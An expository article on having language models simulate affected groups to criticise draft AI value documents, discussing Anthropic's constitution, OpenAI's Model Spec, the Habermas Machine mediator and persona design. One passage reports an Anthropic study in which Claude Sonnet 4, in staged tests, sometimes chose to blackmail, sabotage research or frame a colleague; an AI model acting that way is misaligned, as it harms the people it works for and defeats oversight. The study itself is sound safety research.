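# Simulated stakeholders as critics of draft AI values

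## Why anyone would simulate the people affected by an AI's values

Simulated stakeholder review is a way to criticise draft rules for an AI system before its developer adopts them. A reviewer gives the draft to a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tells it to object as a member of an affected group would. The group may be a culture, a political camp, a moral tradition, or people who share a situation, such as hospital patients. The drafters read the objections and decide whether to change anything. The method exists because developers now write down the values of systems that millions of people use, and they can't practically consult all of those people on each draft.

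### Value documents and who writes them

A value document is a written statement of how an AI system should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) counts these as the only two stand-alone documents that developers both publish and use to specify values in training. It leaves out Meta's usage policy, Google's app guidelines and xAI's system prompts (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts).

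*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly gives reasons and leaves their application to Claude's judgment, apart from a few things Claude must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to a rulebook. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), it separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can change, and includes sample answers to requests near a difficult boundary.

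Employees write most of both documents. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from research, legal, policy and other departments approves the result. Anthropic names two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and also credits several Claude models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also sought comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. McMullan and Frazier point out that neither document came out of a democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes about what the text means.

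### From text to behaviour

A value document matters more than a public statement would because developers train models on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way Anthropic has done this. Researchers split Claude's constitution into sections and used them to generate conversations in which a user asks for advice on a hard ethical problem. Claude drafted an answer, then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on the rewritten conversations and tested it in staged scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. It misbehaved in 22% of trials before this training and about 1% afterwards. When the researchers skipped the final rewriting step, the rate was 19%. These results show that the text affects how a model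 behaves, but the tests covered only gross misconduct, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong. They don't show how the text affects a model's behavior on questions where people disagree.

The reasons in a value document can matter as much as its rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications that justified the same cheese preferences, one on grounds of affordability and the other on grounds of American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, each on documents discussing a different specification, and then trained both on identical conversations about cheese. The first model then preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The researchers call this a toy experiment, but it gives reviewers grounds to challenge a justification even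 when the rule it supports seems harmless.

OpenAI also uses its Model Spec to grade answers. Its researchers wrote test prompts for each area of the document, and a second model checks whether the answers comply.

Drafts have faults that their writers do not see. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and compared the answers of twelve models from 2024 and 2025. Five were OpenAI models, which share one specification. All five failed a compliance check in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. The researchers traced many of these failures to principles that contradict each other. The three models that checked compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, and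 their disagreements often arose because they interpreted the same wording differently.

Comparing models with each other catches contradictions and loose wording, but it will not reveal when a clear, consistent sentence strikes many people as wrong. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes the problem in legal terms. When written rules don't settle a new case, somebody's values fill the gap, which raises the question of whose values to use.

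### Why drafters cannot ask everyone

The reading alone makes it hard to ask the people concerned, which is the obvious remedy. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the length of Anthropic's document at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which takes nearly two hours to read at an ordinary speed. Askell and colleagues concede that they favored precision over accessibility and wrote mainly for Claude. Someone who reads only Bengali or Swahili would also need a translation before she could object to anything, and a new one after each revision.

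Developers revise their statements of AI values quickly. OpenAI usually aims the Model Spec no more than three months ahead of what its models already do, and Askell and colleagues call their text a perpetual work in progress. Proper deliberation is slower, and *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) notes that its cost limits how often and at what scale anyone can run it. Developers have tried consulting the public, but have reached few people compared with the population affected. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people and concedes that these did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

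Letting anyone comment on draft values saves the work of finding people to ask, but someone then has to read all the comments. In the United States, federal agencies must publish proposed regulations and consider comments from anyone. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million such comments from ten years of rulemaking at 44 agencies. About 25 million of them concerned a single proceeding on internet regulation in 2017, and many of those were template letters from organised campaigns. *DOCKET* could link only about 18% of all comments to any reply from an agency.

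### What a simulated critic is

A simulated critic is a language model instructed to object to a draft as a particular person or kind of person would. The instruction specifying whom to speak as is called a persona prompt. The critic answers within seconds, works in many languages, and can review the draft again after every change.

Some therapists already use an empty chair to represent an absent person, and companies invent typical customers to test product ideas. *The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) applied this idea to politics at a three-day student assembly on campus sustainability. Its tool transcribed the discussion, proposed three kinds of affected people who were not in the room, gave each a biography, and generated their disagreements with what the students had said. One persona, a local business owner, complained that "student enthusiasm and idealistic approaches might overlook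 economic realities". At least two of the groups later asked a panel of experts about small businesses. There were only 19 delegates, all volunteers already keen on the subject, so the group had unusually large blind spots.

Persona prompts can be blunter. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), a study of novice designers, includes a prompt that requires exactly four objections to a design, each from a different, specific group with a single concern. The prompt rules out groups as vague as "residents", allows an aggressive tone, and forbids suggesting fixes.

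The ban on fixes is useful because, without it, a model tends to suggest changes where a person might reject the proposal. When Spangher and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini, a model from 2025, to comment on proposed regulations, 86% of its points recommended a modification, compared with 44% of the points real commenters made. It opposed a proposal outright in 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people.

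### A draft statement and two objections

A draft statement is one proposed sentence or passage of a value document, put up for criticism. The following one is invented:

> In end-of-life questions the assistant treats the patient's own wishes as decisive, whatever the family wants.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life. They also separate the people whose instructions Claude follows from third parties, whose interests it only weighs. At a deathbed, the user may be the daughter and the patient a third party. These general rules don't make clear what Claude should do then, so a developer might well feel the need for a sentence that does.

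A persona prompt for this draft, also invented, could read: "You are a woman of 52 whose mother is dying. In your family, relatives decide together about a sick person's care. Read the sentence and give your strongest objection. Do not suggest new wording." It might return something like this:

> *Invented objection, family-centred tradition:* My mother has never made a decision like this alone, and she would feel abandoned if somebody asked her to. We take on that burden for her. Your assistant takes one sentence from a frightened woman and treats the rest of us as outsiders.

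A second prompt, for a disabled activist, might return this:

> *Invented objection, disability-rights view:* I use a ventilator, and doctors have asked me more than once whether I really want to go on. Your sentence stops the conversation too early when someone says she would rather die than be a burden. Find out who told her she was one, and whether anybody has offered her help at home.

The daughter objects to the last four words of the draft. She may also have exposed an ambiguity, since a mother who wants her family to decide is expressing a wish, and the draft leaves unclear whether handing over the decision counts. The activist accepts that the patient should have the last word but objects to "decisive", because a stated wish may reflect pressure or missing care, and she thinks the assistant should ask before acting on it. Giving relatives more say to satisfy the daughter could make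 matters worse for the activist, because relatives sometimes call a disabled person a burden. Rewriting a sentence under criticism from several sides is a separate problem, and in one system, the Habermas Machine, a model does the rewriting.

### Finding, estimating, consenting

Reviewers may want these objections to reveal a problem they had missed, to show how many people see it as a problem, or to support a claim that the people affected accept the result. The same paragraph of model output can seem to do any of these, but each use requires different evidence to justify it.

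**Finding objections.** For this purpose, the source of an objection hardly matters. An objection about a patient who wants her family to decide is useful if the drafters had not thought of it and it survives scrutiny, even if no real person ever put it that way. A reviewer choosing a tool also needs to know how much it misses, which requires comparing its output with what real people raised. Spangher and colleagues did this for 558 proposed regulations. GPT-5, released in August 2025, produced 38% of the points that real commenters had made. Prompting it with seven stakeholder personas in turn and pooling the results raised the share to 60%, mostly because the persona runs produced several times as many points. In both conditions, only about a fifth of the model's points matched anything a person had submitted. Somebody has to read the rest to determine whether they are insight or padding,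 because this kind of test can't distinguish the two.

The 60% is a poor guide to what a review of a value document would catch, because GPT-5 ran at its low reasoning setting, stronger models have appeared since, and American regulations are more technical than an assistant's values. Arguments from personal experience, such as the ventilator user's, made up 5.8% of the human points in the same data but only 0.8% of GPT-5 mini's, and that weakness seems likely to carry over to such a review.

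**Estimating support.** Running the daughter's prompt a thousand times produces a thousand versions of her objection, but it doesn't show how many people share it or where they live. Counting which objections come up most often across many personas doesn't help either. In Spangher and colleagues' data, people commented on 46% of the provisions in a proposal and concentrated on a few of them, while the models spread their comments over nearly the whole text. Evidence for an estimate has to come from a sample of real people who answered the same question, so that a reviewer can check the simulated answers against theirs. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* attempts such a check with a real deliberative poll, in which a sample of citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue.

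An estimate can affect what goes into the document. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling a provision "contested" and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's when a disagreement persists after informed discussion, belongs to a group rather than scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. A simulated daughter could prompt someone to propose that label for the end-of-life sentence, but only actual families can show whether the disagreement persists after they discuss it.

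Ratification is the step at which people with standing to do so accept or reject a draft. The evidence for it is a record of who was asked, whether they could refuse, and whether a refusal changed anything. Beltoft and colleagues, following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, hold that norms are legitimate only if all those affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. They also insist that developers say whether participants have binding power or are only being consulted. Better prediction cannot replace ratification, because correctly forecasting that the daughter would accept a revised sentence does not mean she has accepted it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) likewise allows policymakers to use synthetic personas to anticipate objections, but holds that a government that owes a community consultation cannot meet that duty by asking a model what the community would say.

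## How critiques change a draft: the Habermas Machine

The daughter and the disabled activist object to the same end-of-life sentence for different reasons, and someone has to write a version both could accept. A mediator model is a language model that does this by turning a group's opinions and critiques into a statement the group might endorse. Google DeepMind built one and named it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The participants discussed British public policy rather than AI, but a developer could put a draft statement through the same steps.

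### From opinions to a revised statement

The system imitates a human mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept. The group members, usually five people, never talk to each other. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

Each member first writes a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions averaged 65 words and typically gave a reason as well as a position. A generative model uses all the opinions to produce 16 candidate statements for the group. DeepMind made this model by fine-tuning Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model from 2022, on statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

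A second, much smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates. The researchers call it a personalised reward model, because it reads one member's opinion next to a candidate and returns a score for how far that member would agree. They trained it on rankings from earlier participants, split into pairs, using a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(s) and r(t) are the scores of statements s and t for one person, then

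> P(she prefers s to t) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about a 73% chance. Sorting a member's 16 scores gives her predicted ballot.

The machine counts the predicted ballots with the Schulze method, a voting rule for ranked ballots, and passes the winning statement to the group. In the main experiments it ran this process several times, so members received several statements, which they ranked themselves. The same method then picked the group's initial statement from their rankings.

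Next, each member privately writes a critique of the initial statement. The generative model is given the critiques, the opinions and the initial statement, and generates new candidates. The reward model predicts new ballots, now using both each member's opinion and their critique. Members rank the revised statements returned to them, then hold a final vote between the best revision and the initial statement.

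The Habermas Machine already contains simulated stakeholders. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans et al., 2026) describes its inner workings as a simulated election, in which each voter is a prediction about a real person, based on a paragraph or two of that person's writing. Humans write all the critiques, although researchers have since trained models to write those too, and humans cast the votes that decide which statement the group adopts. Replacing the human critiques with simulated ones adds a second layer of prediction to the process.

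The researchers removed components of the system to see which mattered, and found that two parts of the simulated election, the reward model and the vote count, contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the results.

### One misread voter

The Schulze method compares the candidates two at a time and counts how many voters prefer one to the other. A candidate that beats every rival wins. Sometimes the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain is as strong as the smallest majority in it. A finishes ahead of C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than the strongest chain from C to A. The method suits candidates written by a model because near-copies of a statement do not split its support.

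Suppose that seven people are voting on three invented replacements for the end-of-life sentence:

- **A:** The assistant asks whether anyone is putting pressure on the patient, then follows her wishes.
- **B:** The assistant follows the patient's wishes, including a wish to leave the decision to her family.
- **C:** The assistant encourages the patient and her family to decide together.

Three people rank them A, B, C. Two find the question about pressure insulting and rank them B, C, A. The last two want everyone in the conversation, dislike the idea of a patient handing the matter over, and rank them C, A, B.

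The reward model has to predict these ballots from what people wrote. One of the three voters who ranked the options A, B, C wrote mostly about how close she is to her family, and the model wrongly predicts that she ranked them C, A, B.

| Comparison | True ballots | With one ballot mispredicted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 5–2 | A wins 5–2 |
| B against C | B wins 5–2 | B wins 4–3 |
| C against A | C wins 4–3 | C wins 5–2 |
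| Schulze winner | A | C |

With the true ballots, A finishes ahead of C because the chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 4. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct victory has a strength of 5 and the only chain back, from B through C to A, has a strength of 4. With the mispredicted ballot, B's victory over C falls to 4, so every chain leading to C has a strength of 4. C's direct victory over A rises to 5, and its chain through A to B also has a strength of 5. The machine would therefore return C, the statement that the misread voter likes least.

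The result is fragile because the majorities in this example form a cycle. A statement that beat each of its rivals by 5–2 would still win if any single ballot were misread, since one ballot can at most turn 5–2 into 4–3. The human stages also offer some protection, because members rank the statements they receive and can criticize the winner, but they can't vote for a statement that the machine never shows them.

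Mistakes of this kind may repeatedly affect the same people. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may predict some members' preferences less accurately than others', such as those of people who belong to underrepresented groups, struggle to put their views into words, or write in non-standard English. Adding participants would not cancel out errors that are all in the same direction. The researchers suggest showing people the ranking the model has predicted for them and letting them correct it, or having the system ask a question when its prediction is uncertain. Anyone running a mediator could adopt the first suggestion without retraining anything.

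### An earlier way of counting

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built a predecessor to the Habermas Machine from a 70-billion-parameter model, which they describe in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Instead of counting ballots, it combined predicted scores, and the researchers tried several formulas for this, called social welfare functions.

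The functions ranged from utilitarian to Rawlsian. The utilitarian function weighs everyone's score equally and picks the statement with the highest average. The Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, picks the statement whose lowest score is highest. In an invented example, a group of five gives one statement scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and everyone gives a second statement a 6. The utilitarian function picks the first statement, because its average is 7.4 rather than 6. The Rawlsian function picks the second, because its least satisfied member gives it 6 rather than 1.

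The later system uses rankings because scores are hard to compare between people. One member's 9 may be another's 6, and someone who exaggerates her dislike can lower a statement's overall score. A ranking limits how much anyone gains by exaggerating, but it discards how strongly people feel, such as when one person hates a statement that others merely find second-best.

People preferred the 2022 system's statements to those of models working from a prompt alone more than 70% of the time. Bakker and colleagues also left some members' opinions out without telling anyone, and those members were more likely to reject the resulting statement. A reviewer can use a similar test to check whether a critic's objection affected the draft, by deleting the objection, running the revision again, and seeing whether the text changes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes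 doing this clause by clause, so that participants can look up what their contribution influenced.

### What happened when people used it

Tessler and colleagues collected their data between January and August 2023, using a system built on a 2022 model. That system, a fine-tuned Chinchilla, still appeared to perform better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from 2024 that the researchers prompted but did not specially train. Their 2026 paper discusses these experiments and adds none with newer models.

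The best-known result compares the machine with human mediators. The researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random as mediator. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length.

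A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than the human mediators' statements. The panel saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority. The human mediators were amateurs. The experiment compared first drafts, written without critiques, so it doesn't show whether a person or a model makes better use of criticism.

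Other experiments did test the critique round. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 245 people wrote critiques and then ranked statements, some of which took the critiques into account and some of which ignored them. Participants ranked the statements that used their critiques above those that didn't, and length did not explain the difference. This is the most useful experiment in the study for anyone who wants to revise a draft through criticism, because it isolates what the critiques contributed.

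Deliberation also left the groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller camp's share from the larger's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in the first set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores did not change in a control experiment where 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement. In an exploratory analysis, people converged in a similar way in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the effect may come from having a good group statement, whether a person or the machine writes it.

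To find out whose views the statements reflected, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured where it fell on a line from "no" to "yes" on the question. They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining the group statement's position. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The minority's weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, matching its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues think the initial statement appeals mostly to the majority, so the minority criticizes it and the revision moves towards those critics.

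If that explanation is right, it depends on satisfied members having little to say. A simulated critic told to object always finds something to say, so the critiques from a panel of such critics would not show the mediator which of them could have accepted the draft unchanged. A reviewer who wants to keep that information should let critics approve a draft, and should ask how serious each objection is.

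The measurement also can't show whether a particular reason survived, because a line from "no" to "yes" shows only which side a statement leans towards. The activist's point about missing care could disappear from the text without changing the statement's position on the line.

The revised statements gave the minority extra weight, but participants were somewhat more likely to join the majority than the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

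The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Endorsement and convergence were similar. On five of the nine questions, groups that had no contact with one another shifted in the same direction. For instance, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

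### Trusting the machine because it seems neutral

The machine may have influenced shifts like the one on asylum. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a version of this concern in a May 2025 letter in *Science*. According to MINT Research's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because it seemed objective, without understanding design choices such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes their central point that "different social choice procedures can generate very different collective choices from the same inputs".

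In the example with seven invented voters, C would have beaten A by four votes to three if the generative model had never written statement B, without any voter changing their mind. In the example with scores, switching from the average to the lowest score changed the winner. Tessler and colleagues told participants that an algorithm wrote the statements, but participants couldn't learn from this that another reasonable rule would have given them a different statement.

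The study contains some evidence on whether the machine steered people. In the citizens' assembly, the researchers checked whether groups moved towards "yes" more often when the machine's statements leaned that way. The estimate was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. That counts against a large effect of slanted statements, although a small one could have gone undetected. The check doesn't test Cohen and Kugelberg's suggestion about perceived objectivity. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same statement under different labels, or tell some of them how the rule works and what the alternatives were.

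The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues does not mention the letter, but it discusses some of the same issues. The researchers accept that a language model's opacity can undermine the legitimacy of what it produces. They address this by building fairness into separate parts of the system. Nobody can inspect how a chatbot weighs the opinions it summarises, but the Habermas Machine has an explicit counting rule that organisers can examine and replace, for example with one that gives minorities more influence.

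This is an advantage over asking a chatbot for a compromise, but somebody still has to choose the rule. The paper also raises the opposite problem, that people may distrust algorithms even when they perform well, and recommends clear explanations to build confidence. Explanations would help with Cohen and Kugelberg's concern only if they also covered what the system might have produced instead. A reviewer could count the same ballots under two or three rules and show the group every statement that wins under any of them.

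### Whether to aim for agreement at all

Other critics think the system has the wrong goal. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about a machine that generates consensus, including what kind of agreement it produces and how morally inclusive it is. As Zaghouani summarises the argument, Habermas never said that deliberation should be organised to end in consensus. Openness to agreement is a condition of good-faith discussion rather than its product.

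*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) notes that Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". According to the paper, a round cannot end with a finding that the members hold irreconcilable positions, because the Habermas Machine has to output a statement. Participants write and vote alone and never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it. The designers also chose the kinds of questions people discussed and removed those they thought likely to provoke offensive comments.

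Deliberative democrats usually hold that a group decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning, not from merely adding up preferences (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). On this view, a 56% preference for the machine's statements is irrelevant to their legitimacy. A critique in Communications of the ACM likewise calls the findings statistically sound but the study's idea of deliberation overly simplistic.

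The experiments can't resolve this because none of them compared the machine with an ordinary conversation. Even in the control experiment, people could only rate each other's opinions, not reply to them.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of the objection in 2024, when they wrote that a group statement need not express a single view and that people might endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. The 2026 paper adds that common ground can take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which sets an agenda for the next discussion. The researchers describe the machine's outputs as proposals that participants can criticise, refine and ultimately reject. They also report that participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

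This answers the charge that the machine closes the debate. Another of Palomo Hernández's complaints, that the system is utilitarian, now looks dated because it fits the averaged scores of 2022 better than the ranked ballots of 2024. But the reward model still selects for agreement. A statement that records a disagreement reaches the group only if the model predicts that members will rank it above the alternatives, and a vaguer statement that offends nobody may well rank higher. The 2026 paper concedes that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce short, bland statements with little content.

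Zaghouani would change what the system selects for. Each candidate would have to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the conflicts of value that remain. Its score would combine predicted endorsement with coverage of the different camps, and would fall if it left out an important objection. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The design has no test results. Somebody would also have to set the weights in the formula, so Cohen and Kugelberg's objection would apply here too. A reviewer can already get the line about remaining conflicts by asking for it in the mediator's instructions.

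### When the text is an AI value

A country can have only one voting age, so people who disagree about it must compromise or outvote each other, but an assistant can treat different users differently. OpenAI's Model Spec already contains defaults that users can change, and for many disagreements a default with an alternative would serve people better than a sentence that everyone half accepts. Adjustable defaults stop working when one user's setting affects somebody else. If the daughter is the user and her mother is the patient, the daughter's setting would determine how much her mother's wishes count. Drafters most need an agreed rule in cases like this, so a reviewer should check whether a disagreement is of this kind before asking a mediator to settle it.

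Vague wording also does more damage in a value document than in a citizens' assembly's statement. If assembly members adopt a sentence that they each read differently, they or their legislators can argue about the details later, but a model trained on that sentence has to settle them in every conversation where it applies. Zhang and colleagues found that even models checking compliance with the same specification often disagreed about what its words required. A vote on endorsement won't catch this, because each member approves of her own reading. It would help to give members a few concrete cases, ask what the revised sentence requires in each, and reject the wording if their answers differ.

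Two people may endorse a sentence for incompatible reasons, and a mediator may blend those reasons into a justification that neither of them holds. This is often harmless in politics, but in the experiment by Li and colleagues with two specifications about cheese, the justification shaped what a model did on unrelated subjects. Critics should therefore see the reasons attached to a draft statement and be able to object to them separately.

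The original Habermas Machine gives every member an equal vote, and Spang and Coeckelbergh object in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes* that this is harder to defend when some people have far more to lose. The objection seems stronger for AI values, since a rule about end-of-life conversations matters a great deal to someone on a ventilator and hardly at all to most people who use an assistant to write emails. If the ventilator user's vote counted for more, someone would have to decide how much more. The Rawlsian function avoids that decision, but it would let a single member who overstated her objection block a statement that suited everyone else. It may be better to keep the votes equal and require a written answer to any serious objection from a person the rule directly affects.

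Finally, the people affected by a widely used assistant live in many countries and write in many languages. Tessler and colleagues recruited only UK residents and say they don't know whether the results would hold for other groups, though they see no particular reason to think they wouldn't. The reward model learned from British participants answering questions about British policy, so a developer would need to collect new rankings before trusting its predictions about families in Lagos or Dhaka.

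The groups were also tiny compared with the population a value document affects. To include more people, the 2026 paper suggests splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves minority views. If one in ten people hold an opinion and seating is random, each of them has about a 39% chance of being the only person at their table who holds it. That person's objection would reach the next stage only if the table's statement included it.

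## Choosing whom to simulate and building the critics

A mediator model can work only with the objections it receives. If nobody simulates a ventilator user, the end-of-life sentence won't reflect her point about missing care, however the ballots are counted. Before generating critiques, a reviewer has to decide whom to simulate and how much to tell the model about them.

### Drawing up the list

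The quickest method is for the drafters to write the list themselves. For the end-of-life sentence they would probably think of patients, relatives, doctors and perhaps clergy. They will miss the people a review needs most, those whose situations none of the drafters has come across.

A model can produce a longer list in seconds. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, who has a stake in an AI system that determines whether someone needs surgery. It named surgeons, primary care physicians, radiologists, nurses, administrators, family members and three kinds of patient. The list is sensible, but nearly everyone on it is already involved with the hospital. It omits interpreters, disability organisations and people who stay away from hospitals because of the cost. A model probably names the roles that appear most often in writing on a subject,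 so it may help to show it the obvious list and ask who is missing.

When the people to simulate are sampled from population data, neither the drafters nor the model chooses them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. A survey firm recruited them online, using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample missed some of its targets. People without a high school degree made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%, southerners 30.2% against 38.0%, and Democrats 35.3% against 27.0%. Everyone took part in English, and more than a quarter of those who finished the first round did not complete the second.

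Even a perfect sample misses rare situations. If one person in 5,000 used a ventilator at home (an invented figure), about four in five samples of this size would include no ventilator users. A sample also weights groups by size, even though the end-of-life sentence matters far more to some people than to others. A sample is suited to estimating how common a view is. For finding objections, it makes more sense to start with the drafters' list, ask a model to extend it, and let outsiders add to the result.

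### The Empty Chair: choosing from the conversation

Fulay and Roy had their model use what the people present had said to choose which absent people to simulate. They got the idea from an earlier student assembly, where participants struggled to play their predefined roles convincingly.

Their own test took up one hour of the three-day assembly on campus sustainability. The 19 delegates split into four groups, and each group spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts. GPT-4o then used a transcript of the discussion to write biographies of three absent people, at least one of whom had to have little interest in sustainability. Local business owners and university facilities staff came up often. The delegates took turns reading the biographies aloud and picked one. The facilitator clicked on that biography to show what the person disagreed with and found missing, and the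 group discussed whether to take it into account. The facilitator could also generate a question for the panel in the persona's name.

The delegates apparently gave the tool an average of 6.16 on a seven-point scale for sparking discussion of missing perspectives, and 5.61 for usefulness. The questions it generated scored lowest, at 5.42. One group proposed asking the panel how smaller institutions could afford sustainable practices, and another wanted to know how the university's environmental policies might affect small businesses nearby. Both questions closely followed ones the personas had raised. The delegates left out most of the personas' other questions, and some complained that the questions were too general or repeated what the group had already written.

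The prompt may explain some of this, since it included instructions to keep questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the persona's background. A reviewer who wants sharp objections to a draft should ask for specific questions that draw on that background. The prompt's instructions not to be overly polite or positive, and not to mention the persona's demographics, are worth copying.

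Delegates sometimes pushed back at personas who seemed too self-interested, and found those who sounded like themselves less useful. A few delegates came to care about the characters. One student defended Tony, an invented business owner who couldn't afford to care about the climate in the way the delegates did. In surveys before the assembly and after the session, the delegates' empathy for people with other views on sustainability rose from 5.47 to 6.11. Fulay and Roy do not attribute the change to the tool, because the delegates had spent the rest of the day in other discussions and the study had no comparison group.

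Nobody asked real business owners or facilities workers whether the personas represented their views. The study shows that simulated people can prompt questions a group might otherwise have missed, but leaves open whether real people would recognise themselves in the personas. One delegate worried that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without presenting them as characters. Others said the biographies made the concerns feel real. For reviewing a value document, the first delegate's suggestion seems safer, because drafters can judge an objection on its merits without being swayed by sympathy for a character.

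### Mapping who disagrees with whom

Yadav and colleagues studied three AI systems, for medical diagnosis, fraud detection and self-driving vehicles. They had GPT-4o name nine stakeholders for each system: three groups of users, three groups directly affected by the system's decisions, and three groups indirectly affected. They used these lists to map conflicts between the simulated parties.

The researchers wrote a one-line description of each stakeholder, such as surgeons using the diagnosis assistant, and reworded it in six ways. For each version, a language model then picked the applicable risks from a catalogue compiled by IBM. The researchers kept a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared under every wording that produced any risks. They counted a conflict whenever one stakeholder had a risk that another lacked.

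By this count, stakeholders conflicted over 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 14 of 25 in self-driving vehicles and 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis. These rates are weak evidence about real surgeons or patients, whom the researchers did not consult. With eight or nine stakeholders, a single exception creates a conflict. A risk that appears under only five of six wordings counts as absent, so some of the conflicts may come from the wording alone.

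The strict rule is useful if a reviewer wants to claim that a simulated party reliably raises a concern. A reviewer looking for objections that the drafters missed should instead keep everything that turns up even once, because an unusual point is more likely to be new. One of the nine stakeholders in fraud detection raised no risks under any wording, and the researchers dropped it from the results. In a review of values, silence could mean that the prompt failed or that the stakeholder has no complaint, and the reviewer should find out which before dropping anyone.

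The most useful part of the method is how it explains a conflict. For each stakeholder and risk, a model writes a rule with an IF clause, which gives the reasons for the judgement, and a DESPITE clause, which gives the considerations against it. Take the risk that the end-of-life sentence shuts relatives out. Invented rules for the two critics might read:

> **Daughter:** a risk, IF families share the burden of deciding, DESPITE some relatives putting pressure on the patient.
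>
> **Activist:** not a risk, IF relatives may put pressure on the patient, DESPITE families often sharing the burden.

The daughter's reason is the activist's counterargument, and vice versa. Yadav and colleagues detect this by comparing the meaning of one party's IF clause with that of the other's DESPITE clause, in both directions, and taking the higher similarity as the conflict score. A high score suggests that both parties see the same considerations but weigh them differently, so someone has to decide between them. When the score is low, the parties may have different concerns, and one revised sentence might satisfy both. These scores mostly reflect shared subject matter, so a person should still read the pairs of clauses.

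### How much to tell the model

All of these critics ran on a label or an invented biography. A reviewer can supply much more. Grounding data is whatever the model receives about the people it speaks for, and it gets more expensive roughly in this order:

| Grounding data | What the model receives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "A disabled activist" | Almost nothing |
| Identity-coded name | A name that suggests a gender or ethnicity | Almost nothing |
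| Profile | A short biography, invented or self-written | Minutes of writing |
| Survey answers | A person's answers to many questions | Around an hour of the person's time, and payment |
| Interview | A transcript of about 6,500 words | Two hours, payment, consent and secure storage |
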